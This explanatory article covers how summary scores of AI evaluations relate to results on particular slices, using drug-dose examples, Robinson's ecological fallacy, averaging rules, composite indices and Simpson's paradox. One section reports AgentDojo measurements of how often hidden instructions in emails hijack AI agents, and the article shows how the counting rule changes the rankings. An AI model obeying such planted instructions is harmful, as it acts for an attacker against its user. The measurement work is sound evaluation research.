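# Summary scores of AI behaviour and what they imply about particular cases

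## What does a summary score say about a model?

A summary score is a single number that an evaluator computes from an AI system's results on many questions or tasks. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly. Developers publish such scores when they release a model, and customers, regulators and journalists use them to judge what the model can do. They often want to know about one particular use, and a correct score can lead them to a false conclusion about it.

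Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Fifty of the questions are about drug doses, and the model gets 25 of those wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Everything else | 925 | 25 | 950 |
| All questions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The model answers 95% of these questions correctly, but only half of the ones about drug doses. Dose questions make up 50 of the test's 1,000 questions, so the 25 it gets wrong lower its total score by only 2.5 percentage points.

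An *item* is one question, task or scenario that an evaluator gives a model, and the *item-level results* record what the model did on each item and how the evaluator scored it. A *summary score* is one number computed from many item-level results. A *summary claim* is a statement, in numbers or words, about the model's behaviour as a whole, such as "it scores 95%" or "it is good at medicine". A *slice* is a subset of cases, such as the 50 dose questions, and a *slice claim* is a statement about the model's behaviour within one slice. The *mix* is the share of all cases that falls in each slice, here 5% doses and 95% everything else. The mix is a feature of the test, and the same model would have a much lower overall accuracy in a pharmacy where half of all questions concern doses.

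Evaluators cut slices by context, by interval or by group of people, and medical testing has real examples of each. The type of prescription error is a context. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, ChatGPT detected 44.68% of 94 errors in usage and dosage, but 72.22% of 18 errors in the form of a drug or its route into the body. (Another category, on allergy tests, held two items. One of the five models scored 50% there, on the strength of a single answer.)

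An interval is a range of some quantity, such as difficulty, stated confidence, length or time. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* splits its medication questions into 282 of lower and 318 of higher difficulty. Even on the easier set, with drug references at hand, the conversational medical system AMIE scored 73.8% and primary care physicians 67.4%. Scores can also be split by groups of people. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling in people living with HIV*, the models did best on how to take a drug and worst on medication for special populations, a pharmacist's term for patients such as pregnant women and children.

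### True claims and warranted claims

Three questions about the worked case need separate answers: whether the summary is true, whether the slice claim is true, and whether anyone has good reason to believe it.

Whether the summary is true depends on what it is meant to describe. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance across the larger population of similar questions. Measuring a benchmark accuracy of 95% is mostly a matter of counting correct answers, though a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. If the 95% is meant as generalized accuracy, it is an estimate, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4% if the 1,000 questions are a random draw from that population.

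The same calculation for the dose questions gives an interval of roughly 36% to 64%. Fifty items are too few to show precisely how bad the model is at doses, but they are enough to rule out 95%.

A claim is *warranted* when the evidence offered for it supports it, whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers have long distinguished warrant from truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains that the traditional analysis of knowledge requires that a belief be true and that the believer be justified in holding it. The entry finds the need for something like justification already in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates remarks that true opinion is in general not enough for knowledge.

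A slice claim can be true by luck. Suppose instead that none of the 1,000 questions concerns doses. The model again scores 95%, and a buyer concludes that it is 95% reliable on doses. A year later a pharmacist asks it 400 dose questions and it gets 380 right. The buyer's claim was true all along, but the buyer had no evidence about doses and would have concluded the same about a model with the same score that gets half its doses wrong. Keith Lehrer, one of several philosophers quoted on this point in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, holds that someone who accepts something without evidence and happens to be right still does not know it.

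A claim about a model's accuracy can also be warranted but false. If a model's real accuracy on dose questions is 90%, it will get 95 or more right in about 6% of random samples of 100 questions. An evaluator who drew one of those samples would have reasonable evidence for a figure that is too high.

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) classifies claims that go beyond the observed cases as supported, defeated by specific evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or too imprecise. His example is an invented law firm that will accept substantive defects in at most 3% of AI-drafted memos after a lawyer's review. The firm tests 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice of dismissal.

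On termination clauses, one final memo in 200 has a defect, and the upper confidence bound of 2.35% is below the tolerance, so the claim is supported. When the firm plants irrelevant cases in the search results, two memos in 200 have a defect. The observed rate is only 1%, but the upper bound rises to 3.11%, which is above the tolerance, so the claim is unresolved. On reasonable notice, 18 memos in 200 have a defect, and even the lower bound of 5.90% is above the tolerance, so the claim is defeated. Performance after a software update is unresolved because nobody has tested it. Pooling the two kinds of request under ordinary conditions would give 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75%, which is far from both the 0.5% observed on termination clauses and the 9% observed on reasonable notice.

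Under this scheme, the claim "95% reliable on drug doses" is defeated in the original case and unresolved where the test had no dose questions. Adding more questions of the kinds already in the test would not resolve it. Reynolds takes the reason from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations fit rival generalisations equally well. A high score on a test without dose questions fits both "good at medical questions" and "good at medical questions other than those about doses", because the two descriptions differ only on questions the test left out.

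Background knowledge sometimes favours the broader description, and Reynolds counts it as one source of warrant, alongside direct sampling of the target cases, deliberate variation of the conditions, and replication. But if the buyer relies on background knowledge, the buyer has to say what it is, because it isn't part of the 95% figure.

### The fallacy of division and the ecological fallacy

Logicians call the step from "95% overall" to "95% on doses" the *fallacy of division*, the mistake of assuming that a property of a whole must belong to its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an excellent investigative team whose members are not necessarily all excellent researchers, because some essential members may have administrative or supporting roles. Someone who sees the 25 wrong doses and concludes that the model is bad at medicine makes the reverse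 mistake, the *fallacy of composition*.

Statisticians have a related, narrower term, the *ecological fallacy*. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* quotes a definition of it as the mistaken assumption that an association between two variables measured on groups equals the association between the same variables in individuals. Writers also use the term loosely for any inference from group to member. The dose example involves a rate and no association, so strictly "division" is the better name for it.

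Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, made the ecological fallacy famous. It used figures on birthplace and literacy from the 1930 US census for people aged ten and over. Of the 13.2 million foreign-born people, 1.3 million (9.9%) were illiterate, compared with 2.6 million (3.1%) of the 84.1 million native-born. Foreign birth and illiteracy were weakly correlated, at +.118 on a scale from −1 to +1.

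Robinson then repeated the calculation using only the percentages for the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions and got −.619. Using state percentages, he got −.526. (In 2011, Te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that he had used the wrong state data and corrected that figure to −.46, which is still negative.) An analyst who had only the regional percentages might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives, when they were less literate. Immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

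Even when a group-level correlation has the right sign, its size can be very wrong. Robinson found a correlation between race and illiteracy of .203 among persons and .946 across the nine divisions.

His explanation applies directly to test scores. A regional percentage comes from the margins of a table (its row and column totals), and many different sets of inner cells fit the same margins. In the worked case, the totals (950 right and 50 wrong, 50 dose questions and 950 others) would be the same whether the model got every dose question right or every one wrong.

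Robinson was not the first to see the problem. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer point to a 1939 article on the same fallacy by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, and credit Selvin with naming it in 1958. But Robinson's paper is the one researchers remembered. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, restates its message as the claim that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations.

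Epidemiologists may have taken the warning too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a resulting habit among them of treating individual-level associations as inherently more truthful. If a hospital will use one model for all its questions, in the same mix as the test, and cares equally about every error, the total of 95% is the right number to use. It doesn't need the separate figure for doses, though readers of AI tests can be tempted to trust such figures more, as epidemiologists did with individual-level associations.

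### Five forms of summary claim

A percentage is one of several common ways to summarise a model's behaviour. Readers tend to infer a more specific claim from each of them.

| Form | Example | Finer claim that readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "The model scores 95%" | It scores about 95% on doses |
| Rank | "Model A beats model B" | A beats B on doses |
| No change | "Accuracy is the same after the update" | The model handles each question as it did before |
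| Trend | "Scores are rising every year" | Answers about doses are improving every year |
| General sentence | "The model is honest" | It is being honest in this conversation |

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models and found that some total scores represent their subject areas well and others poorly. Thinning out over-represented material left accuracy fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted it substantially on the biomedical test PubMedQA. A reader cannot tell from the total alone which kind of test produced it. Equal scores can also come from different behaviour. The models that NIST analysed averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when given the same question again, but their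 performance varied more between questions.

Model rankings vary more across subjects than a single league table implies. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between Science and Art & Sports.

A summary score can stay almost the same while results on individual items change. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. The median shift in the total score was .0068 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change per item, ignoring direction, had a median of .0678, about ten times as large. The total moved less because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. Reynolds cautions that the comparisons share items and related models, so they describe that dataset and not evaluations in general.

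Claims about trends often rest on scores two steps removed from individual test items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many tests on a common scale, using a model's average on each test as input. The roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, enter as one number. The paper uses averages because item-level results do not exist for many tests, and it acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one test into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight. A model can rise on such a scale without getting better at questions about doses. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that telling whether a gain reflects real improvement or an artefact of the test requires looking at the items.

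Some general sentences do imply something about every case. Vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as "hallucination-free", meaning free of invented content. If that had been true, the next answer would have contained no hallucination, just as a perfect score on 1,000 questions implies a perfect score on the 50 about doses. But Magesh and colleagues, whose evaluation Reynolds reports, found no empirical evidence for the claim and measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. "The model is honest" is harder to assess because a speaker may mean that it is always honest or that it usually is, and "usually" leaves open what it will do in any one conversation.

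## How are summary scores and summary statements made?

To produce a headline such as "the model scores 80% on graduate-level science", an evaluator puts questions to the model, scores each answer, decides how to handle failed runs, averages the results, perhaps combines them with results from other tests, and describes the outcome in words. Some of these choices can change which model ranks highest.

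### Scoring one item

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The evaluator sends the model a question with four possible answers and an instruction on how to reply, and keeps a transcript of what the model received and wrote. A short program then searches the reply for the letter of the chosen answer and gives a score of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

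Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared four popular programs for running the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and found that each words the instructions differently. When it tried different prompts and settings on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so that spread is not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same program varied about as much.

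The set-up affects scores more when the model acts as an agent, working through a task with software tools. The program that runs the model and gives it these tools is called a *scaffold*, and a score on an agent test reflects both the model and its scaffold. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

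Open-ended answers need a different kind of scorer. SWE-bench Verified runs the model's code against a set of automatic checks. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a second language model to grade each answer, and the choice of grader can noticeably change the score.

Where a task has stages, someone has to decide what a half-finished task is worth. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, recalculated published results under different scoring rules. One of their cases is TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, for which two documented runs cover the same 34 tasks. With partial credit for progress, the run that used Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.3% and the run that used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.6%. When only finished tasks count, Sonnet 4 leads by 14.7% to 11.8%. (That lead amounts to one task, five against four.)

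### Failed and missing runs

Some runs produce no usable answer because the connection fails, the reply breaks off, or the model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. In an experiment on companies that host open models, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining errors as wrong answers. Some hosts' scores fell substantially because their servers had rejected requests, which is unrelated to the model's knowledge of the subject. Epoch AI used this rule only to compare hosts. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, it normally makes sure no such errors remain.

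Leaving out failed runs also has a drawback, because the score on the full benchmark is then unknown. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, which is 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed the other 23, to 71.4%, if it solved them all.

Qin and Tong also discuss a computer security test with 78 tasks, on which a Gemini model stopped after 42. They decline to give the model a score. Counting the other 36 tasks as failures would invent results, and dropping them would score Gemini on a different set of tasks from its competitors.

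Gaps also arise when a test grows. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, has 1,055 problems and results for 72 models. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that only 88.8% of the possible results exist, because older models were tested on earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. If the later problems are harder, a plain average over the problems each model attempted will make the older models look better than they would on the full set.

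### Averaging within a test

Once every item has a score, the evaluator has to choose how to average the scores. Suppose two models take a medical test of 100 questions in three categories.

| | Diagnosis (80 questions) | Drug doses (10) | Patient advice (10) | Average over questions | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 right (90%) | 4 right (40%) | 5 right (50%) | 81% | 60% |
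| Model B | 60 right (75%) | 8 right (80%) | 7 right (70%) | 75% | 75% |

The average over questions, or *micro-average*, is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions. By this measure, Model A leads by 6 points. The average over categories, or *macro-average*, is the mean of the three category percentages, and by this measure Model B leads by 15 points.

Diagnosis makes up 80% of the micro-average, because it makes up 80% of the questions, but only a third of the macro-average. One more correct answer on doses raises the macro-average by 3.3 points, while one more on diagnosis raises it by 0.4. The micro-average is the better choice for a hospital whose questions resemble the test. A hospital that needs competence in all three areas has reason to look at the macro-average, but that figure is less precise because two thirds of it depends on only 20 questions.

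There are other averages. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning test with 4,520 questions in 23 tasks, uses a harmonic mean, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. Qin and Tong compared two published sets of results for GPT-4o on this test, one from the original paper and one from a later reproduction. The original results are higher on average over questions (22.3% to 21.5%) and over tasks (22.8% to 22.1%). Under the harmonic mean they are lower, 6.0% to 7.9%, because they include at least one task on which GPT-4o scored zero. (The official formula adds a small offset to each score, since a single zero would otherwise make the whole mean zero.)

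A *win rate* is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. In the table, Model B wins two of the three categories, so its win rate against Model A is 67%. The win rate would be the same if B had won those two categories by one question each, because margins don't affect it.

The ranking also depends on which other models are compared. Suppose two more models join, each a little worse than A in every category but better than B at diagnosis. Model A beats both newcomers in all three categories, which, with its one win over B, gives it seven wins out of nine. Model B beats each newcomer in two categories, which, with its two wins over A, gives it six out of nine. A now ranks above B, although neither model has changed.

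### The AgentDojo reversal

A percentage also changes when the evaluator includes different runs in the denominator. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Its attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Qin and Tong took the public records for three models from 2024 and early 2025 and changed only how they counted the runs.

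| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| All available runs | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Average over groups of tasks | 1.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Only runs where the agent also completed the user's task | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst group of tasks | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Under the published rule, Gemini resists attacks better than GPT-4o-mini. Attacks succeeded in 131 of 629 runs (20.8%) for Gemini and 171 of 629 (27.2%) for GPT-4o-mini. The order reverses if we count only the runs in which the agent did what its user had asked. In those runs, attacks succeeded 32.0% of the time against Gemini and 19.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini.

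The reversal happens because the new rule counts only runs where the model finished the user's task, which excludes a different mix of runs for each model. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 27.2% of all runs but only 19.7% of those where it finished the task, so they must have succeeded in more than 27.2% of the excluded runs. Attacks on Gemini, by contrast, succeeded more often in runs where it also finished the task.

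Both figures could be useful. The rate over all runs measures how often an attacker gets what they want, while the rate over completed tasks measures how often an attack succeeds when the user has received the expected result and has little reason to suspect anything.

However, the two ways of counting don't have equal standing. Qin and Tong call both "documented" in their abstract, but in their appendix they list the second as their own proposal and as disputed. Gemini ranks ahead of GPT-4o-mini under both rules they accept for their main analysis, the published one and the one that counts all available runs. Claude ranks first under all five rules.

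### How a test's composition enters its score

Even after an evaluator chooses a micro-average and a denominator, whoever chose the questions has already set the weights in the score. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* presents BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 tests. A language model sorted the questions by subject, by the skill they require and by whether they depend on a particular culture.

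Tests with similar purposes can contain different mixes of subjects. Chatbot Arena, MixEval and MMLU are all used to measure general ability, but questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena and more than half of both MixEval and MMLU. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores higher on MMLU than on the Korean test may be better at English than at Korean, or it may be better at subjects like history than at subjects like physics.

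The researchers then measured how much the mix of questions affects scores. They built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, in MixEval's proportions and in Chatbot Arena's proportions. They repeated this 100 times and scored 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). A model's average accuracy varied across the mixes by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest ranges were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean.

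Those shifts are modest but large enough to reorder models with similar scores. A model's ranks under two mixes differed by a statistically significant amount in 53.3% of cases in English and 54.4% in Korean, though with 100 repetitions even small differences in rank can reach significance. The effect on the choice of model varied. For an English legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B ranked first on questions that matched the use, while Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general set balanced by subject. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the same model was best on both.

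The language model that assigned the subjects got about 87% of them right on a validation set. The researchers checked that their results hold with sorting errors of up to 1.5%, well below the model's error rate of about 13%.

### From the questions on the test to questions like them

Readers of a score usually don't care about the particular questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* observes that people report a result such as 430 correct answers out of 500 because they expect it to generalise. NIST therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's notice, explains how to estimate each.

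The report recommends estimating generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard statistical tool that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so it is 0 when the chance of being right is 50%. The method treats the difficulties of the test questions as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. The evaluator then calculates the generalized accuracy by averaging the system's expected result over the whole curve, including levels of difficulty that no test question had.

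This average can differ from the system's accuracy on a typical question. A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, which the method sets at 0. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its accuracy over the population of questions is about 65%, because its chance of a correct answer falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

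Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, the mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower confidence intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy also allow for the choice of questions. For such a pair, the results justify saying that one model beats the other on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it does so on questions of this kind in general.

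The estimated difficulties also show that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, so an evaluator who used the labels to choose hard questions would often choose the wrong ones.

The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data. Claims about generalized accuracy are difficult to support because nobody drew the test questions at random from a defined population. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) argues that the population of interest depends on the use. It also reports that models tend to succeed or fail together on related questions, and that allowing for this can change the rankings on major benchmarks. Ten variants of one chemistry problem provide less evidence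 than ten unrelated problems, and a confidence interval calculated without allowing for this will be too narrow.

### Combining tests: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A *composite index* combines the results of several tests into one number. The simplest is an average of test scores, which works only if every model has taken the same tests. Otherwise, a model that took only easy tests would look strong. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes the same problem within a single test, where an average over some of the questions depends on how difficult those questions are.

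Educational testers met this problem when they had to compare students who had sat different exams. Their solution, *item response theory*, estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adapts it by treating each whole test as if it were one question. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each AI model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

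expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope (0.21, compared with 0.08). To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

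The formula can be used to compare models that have no test in common, as long as other results link them. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1 and the first has a difficulty of 140. A model that scores 73% on the first test has a capability of about 150. If the same model scores 50% on the second test, that test's difficulty must also be about 150. Another model that takes only the second test and scores 27% therefore has a capability of about 140, and should score about 50% on the first test.

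In practice, all the values have to be estimated together from scores that never fit the formula perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used least squares, which finds the values that minimise the total squared gap between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty on extreme values. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test.

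Epoch AI has since moved the general index to a Bayesian method. The method starts with a very wide range of possible model capabilities and test difficulties and uses the scores to narrow it. It also estimates how noisy each test is. Epoch AI publishes the mean of the plausible values for each model, with a 90% interval around it. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores close to 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

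The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its guide to the index says that values are meaningful only when compared between models. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete. New results for other models may slightly shift a model's value, even if its own scores are unchanged.

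By this stage the original chemistry question has very little effect. It moves the GPQA-Diamond score by half a point, and that score is one of at least four from which Epoch AI estimates the model's capability. The test's weight in that estimate depends on its estimated slope, difficulty and noise, so the weights in this composite come from the statistics and no one chooses them directly.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this assumption is false and adopts it for simplicity, so it is unclear how well the index predicts results on any one test. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* cautions that these indices cannot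 show long-term progress within a field.

### From a number to a sentence

Most people learn the result of an evaluation from a one-sentence summary. Suppose a developer tests a model in August, finds that it refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, and announces, "The model refuses harmful requests." This summary omits the rate, the test and the date, and its present tense makes a past result sound like a lasting trait.

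Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that even treating a score as evidence of capability is an inference, because it assumes a theory of what the capability is and how it shows up in a test. The sentence about refusals likewise assumes that the 1,000 requests resemble the ones real users will make, and that the model has a stable tendency to refuse such requests.

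Linguists call this kind of sentence a *generic*, a general statement with no quantifier such as "all", "most" or "97% of". A generic can be true despite exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although males and ducklings lay none. Similarly, "the model refuses harmful requests" can be true whether the model refuses 97% of them or 99.9%, and there is no agreed rate below which it becomes false. A transcript in which the model helps someone build a weapon would refute "the model always refuses harmful requests" but not the generic. As with the drug doses, the exceptions may all fall in one slice, such as requests written as poems, and a reader can't tell this from the sentence.

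An advantage of vague statements is that they can stay true when a change in method alters the number. In the AgentDojo results, "Claude has the lowest attack success rate of the three" is true under all five ways of counting, while "Gemini has a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini" is true under only three. Qin and Tong recommend reporting separately whether the score, the winner, the full ranking and each pairwise comparison stay the same across methods. A winner that stays the same under every method tried may still change under others. On one document-search test, the same system won under each of five scoring methods, but the winner varied when Qin and Tong extended the analysis to 25 methods.

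Language models now write many summaries, and there is evidence that these summaries contain broader claims than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten models summarise scientific texts and compared 4,900 of the summaries with the originals. They looked for changes such as turning a finding about the patients in a study into a statement about patients in general, or putting a past-tense result in the present tense. Most of the models broadened the conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

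Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine-written summaries with human-written ones. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the machine-written summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of rates. If 10% of the human-written summaries contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of the machine-written ones did.

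The study is only indirect evidence about machine-written summaries of AI evaluations, because its texts were scientific papers. The tasks are similar, though, because an evaluation report also describes results from a limited sample, and "refused 970 of 1,000 requests" is the kind of phrase that a summary shortens to "refuses harmful requests". The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so there is little reason to assume that the problem has gone away by itself, but finding out how common it is would require repeating the study with current models and real evaluation reports.

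## What does an average tell you about its parts?

Two things determine a model's overall failure rate on a test: how often it fails in each slice, and what share of the cases each slice holds. Suppose the test has N cases and every case belongs to exactly one slice. If slice i holds a share wᵢ of the cases and the model fails on a fraction pᵢ of them, that slice adds N × wᵢ × pᵢ failures. Adding up all k slices and dividing by N gives the total failure rate p:

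p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

In the medical test with 50 dose questions, those questions make up 5% of the test and have a failure rate of 50%, while the other 95% have a failure rate of about 2.6%. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2.6%, or about 5%.

The same sum works for accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the college physics questions in MMLU into seven areas. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. (The counts follow from the percentages they report.)

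| Area | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state physics | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Electromagnetism | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| Special relativity | 14 | 10 | 71.4% |
| Thermodynamics | 9 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Quantum mechanics | 23 | 15 | 65.2% |
| Classical physics | 21 | 10 | 47.6% |
| Physics phenomena and application | 17 | 2 | 11.8% |
| All | 102 | 60 | 58.8% |

Someone who sees only the 58.8% average can't work out the seven area scores behind it. They can't tell that the model got every solid-state question right, or that in another area it scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

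### The limits that a total puts on a slice

The total does rule some things out. To see what, treat everything outside the slice as a single second slice. If the slice has share w and failure rate q, and the rest of the test has failure rate r, then

p = wq + (1 − w)r, so q = (p − (1 − w)r) / w

We don't know r, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If r is 0, every failure falls inside the slice and q is p/w. If r is 1, the model fails everything outside the slice and q is (p − (1 − w))/w. Since q must also lie between 0 and 1,

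max(0, (p − (1 − w))/w) ≤ q ≤ min(1, p/w)

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed this method in 1953 in *An Alternative to Ecological Correlation*, a short reply to Robinson's paper. They used group totals to calculate the lowest and highest values that an association among individuals could have.

For a model that fails 2% of the time overall, the range depends heavily on the size of the slice:

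| Slice's share of all cases | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 4% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Suppose a model fails 200 of 10,000 test cases, an overall failure rate of 2%. A slice with 1% of the cases has only 100, so the model could fail every one. A slice with half the cases has 5,000, so its failure rate is at most 4%, even if all 200 failures fall there. In general, when a slice's share of the cases is smaller than the overall failure rate, the model could be failing every case in that slice. This is a problem for safety testing, where the slices people worry about are often rare.

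A summary score alone is sometimes enough to confirm or refute a claim about a slice of the test. If the overall failure rate is 2%, the model fails at most 5% of any slice that holds at least 40% of the questions, because 2%/0.4 is 5%. A model that fails 60% of a test must fail at least about 43% of any slice that holds 70% of the questions, which refutes any claim of a lower failure rate there. If the overall failure rate is exactly 0% or 100%, every slice has that same rate, however small it is.

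The 2% overall failure rate also limits how common bad slices can be. Slices in which the model fails at least half the time can together hold at most 4% of all cases, since any more would push the overall rate above 2%. A low overall rate is therefore good evidence that such slices make up few cases, but it gives no evidence about which slices they are.

All these calculations require the slice's share of the test cases, and they apply only to those cases. A claim about future dose questions also needs a margin for sampling error.

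A partial breakdown can greatly narrow the range of possible failure rates. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cases are about drug interactions, and all 100 are in a pharmacology section where the model failed only 5 of 1,000 cases. The model then failed at most 5 of the 100, so the upper limit on its failure rate for drug interactions drops from 100% to 5%. If a slice is spread over several sections, we can add up the largest number of failures it could contain in each. An evaluator who can't release item-level results can still help readers by publishing totals for each section.

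### How a better model can get a lower score

Comparing two models by their total scores can also mislead if the models faced different mixes of items, for example, if Model A received mostly easy items and Model B mostly hard ones.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| Model B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |

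Model B is better at both easy and hard items, but its overall score is 38.5 points lower. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

It can't happen when both models face the same mix. If slice i has the same share wᵢ for both, and their accuracies in it are aᵢ and bᵢ, the difference between their totals is

B's total − A's total = w₁(b₁ − a₁) + w₂(b₂ − a₂) + … + wₖ(bₖ − aₖ)

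If B is better in every slice, every bracket is positive, and so is the sum. On Model A's mix of questions, B would have scored 89.5%, compared with A's 84%. On Model B's mix, A would have scored 36%, compared with B's 45.5%. The 38.5-point gap between their actual scores can be split into two steps. Switching from A to B on A's mix adds 5.5 points, and then switching B from A's mix to its own subtracts 44.

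A fixed benchmark on which every model answers every question therefore can't produce a full reversal, though a model with the higher total can still be worse in some slices. A full reversal can occur when something other than the evaluator's design decides which model gets which cases. Many companies use a router, a program that sends simple requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, so the expensive model may well have the lower success rate in the company's logs. The same can happen if staff come to trust a model and start giving it harder work, or if older models have taken only the early versions of a growing test, as with LiveCodeBench.

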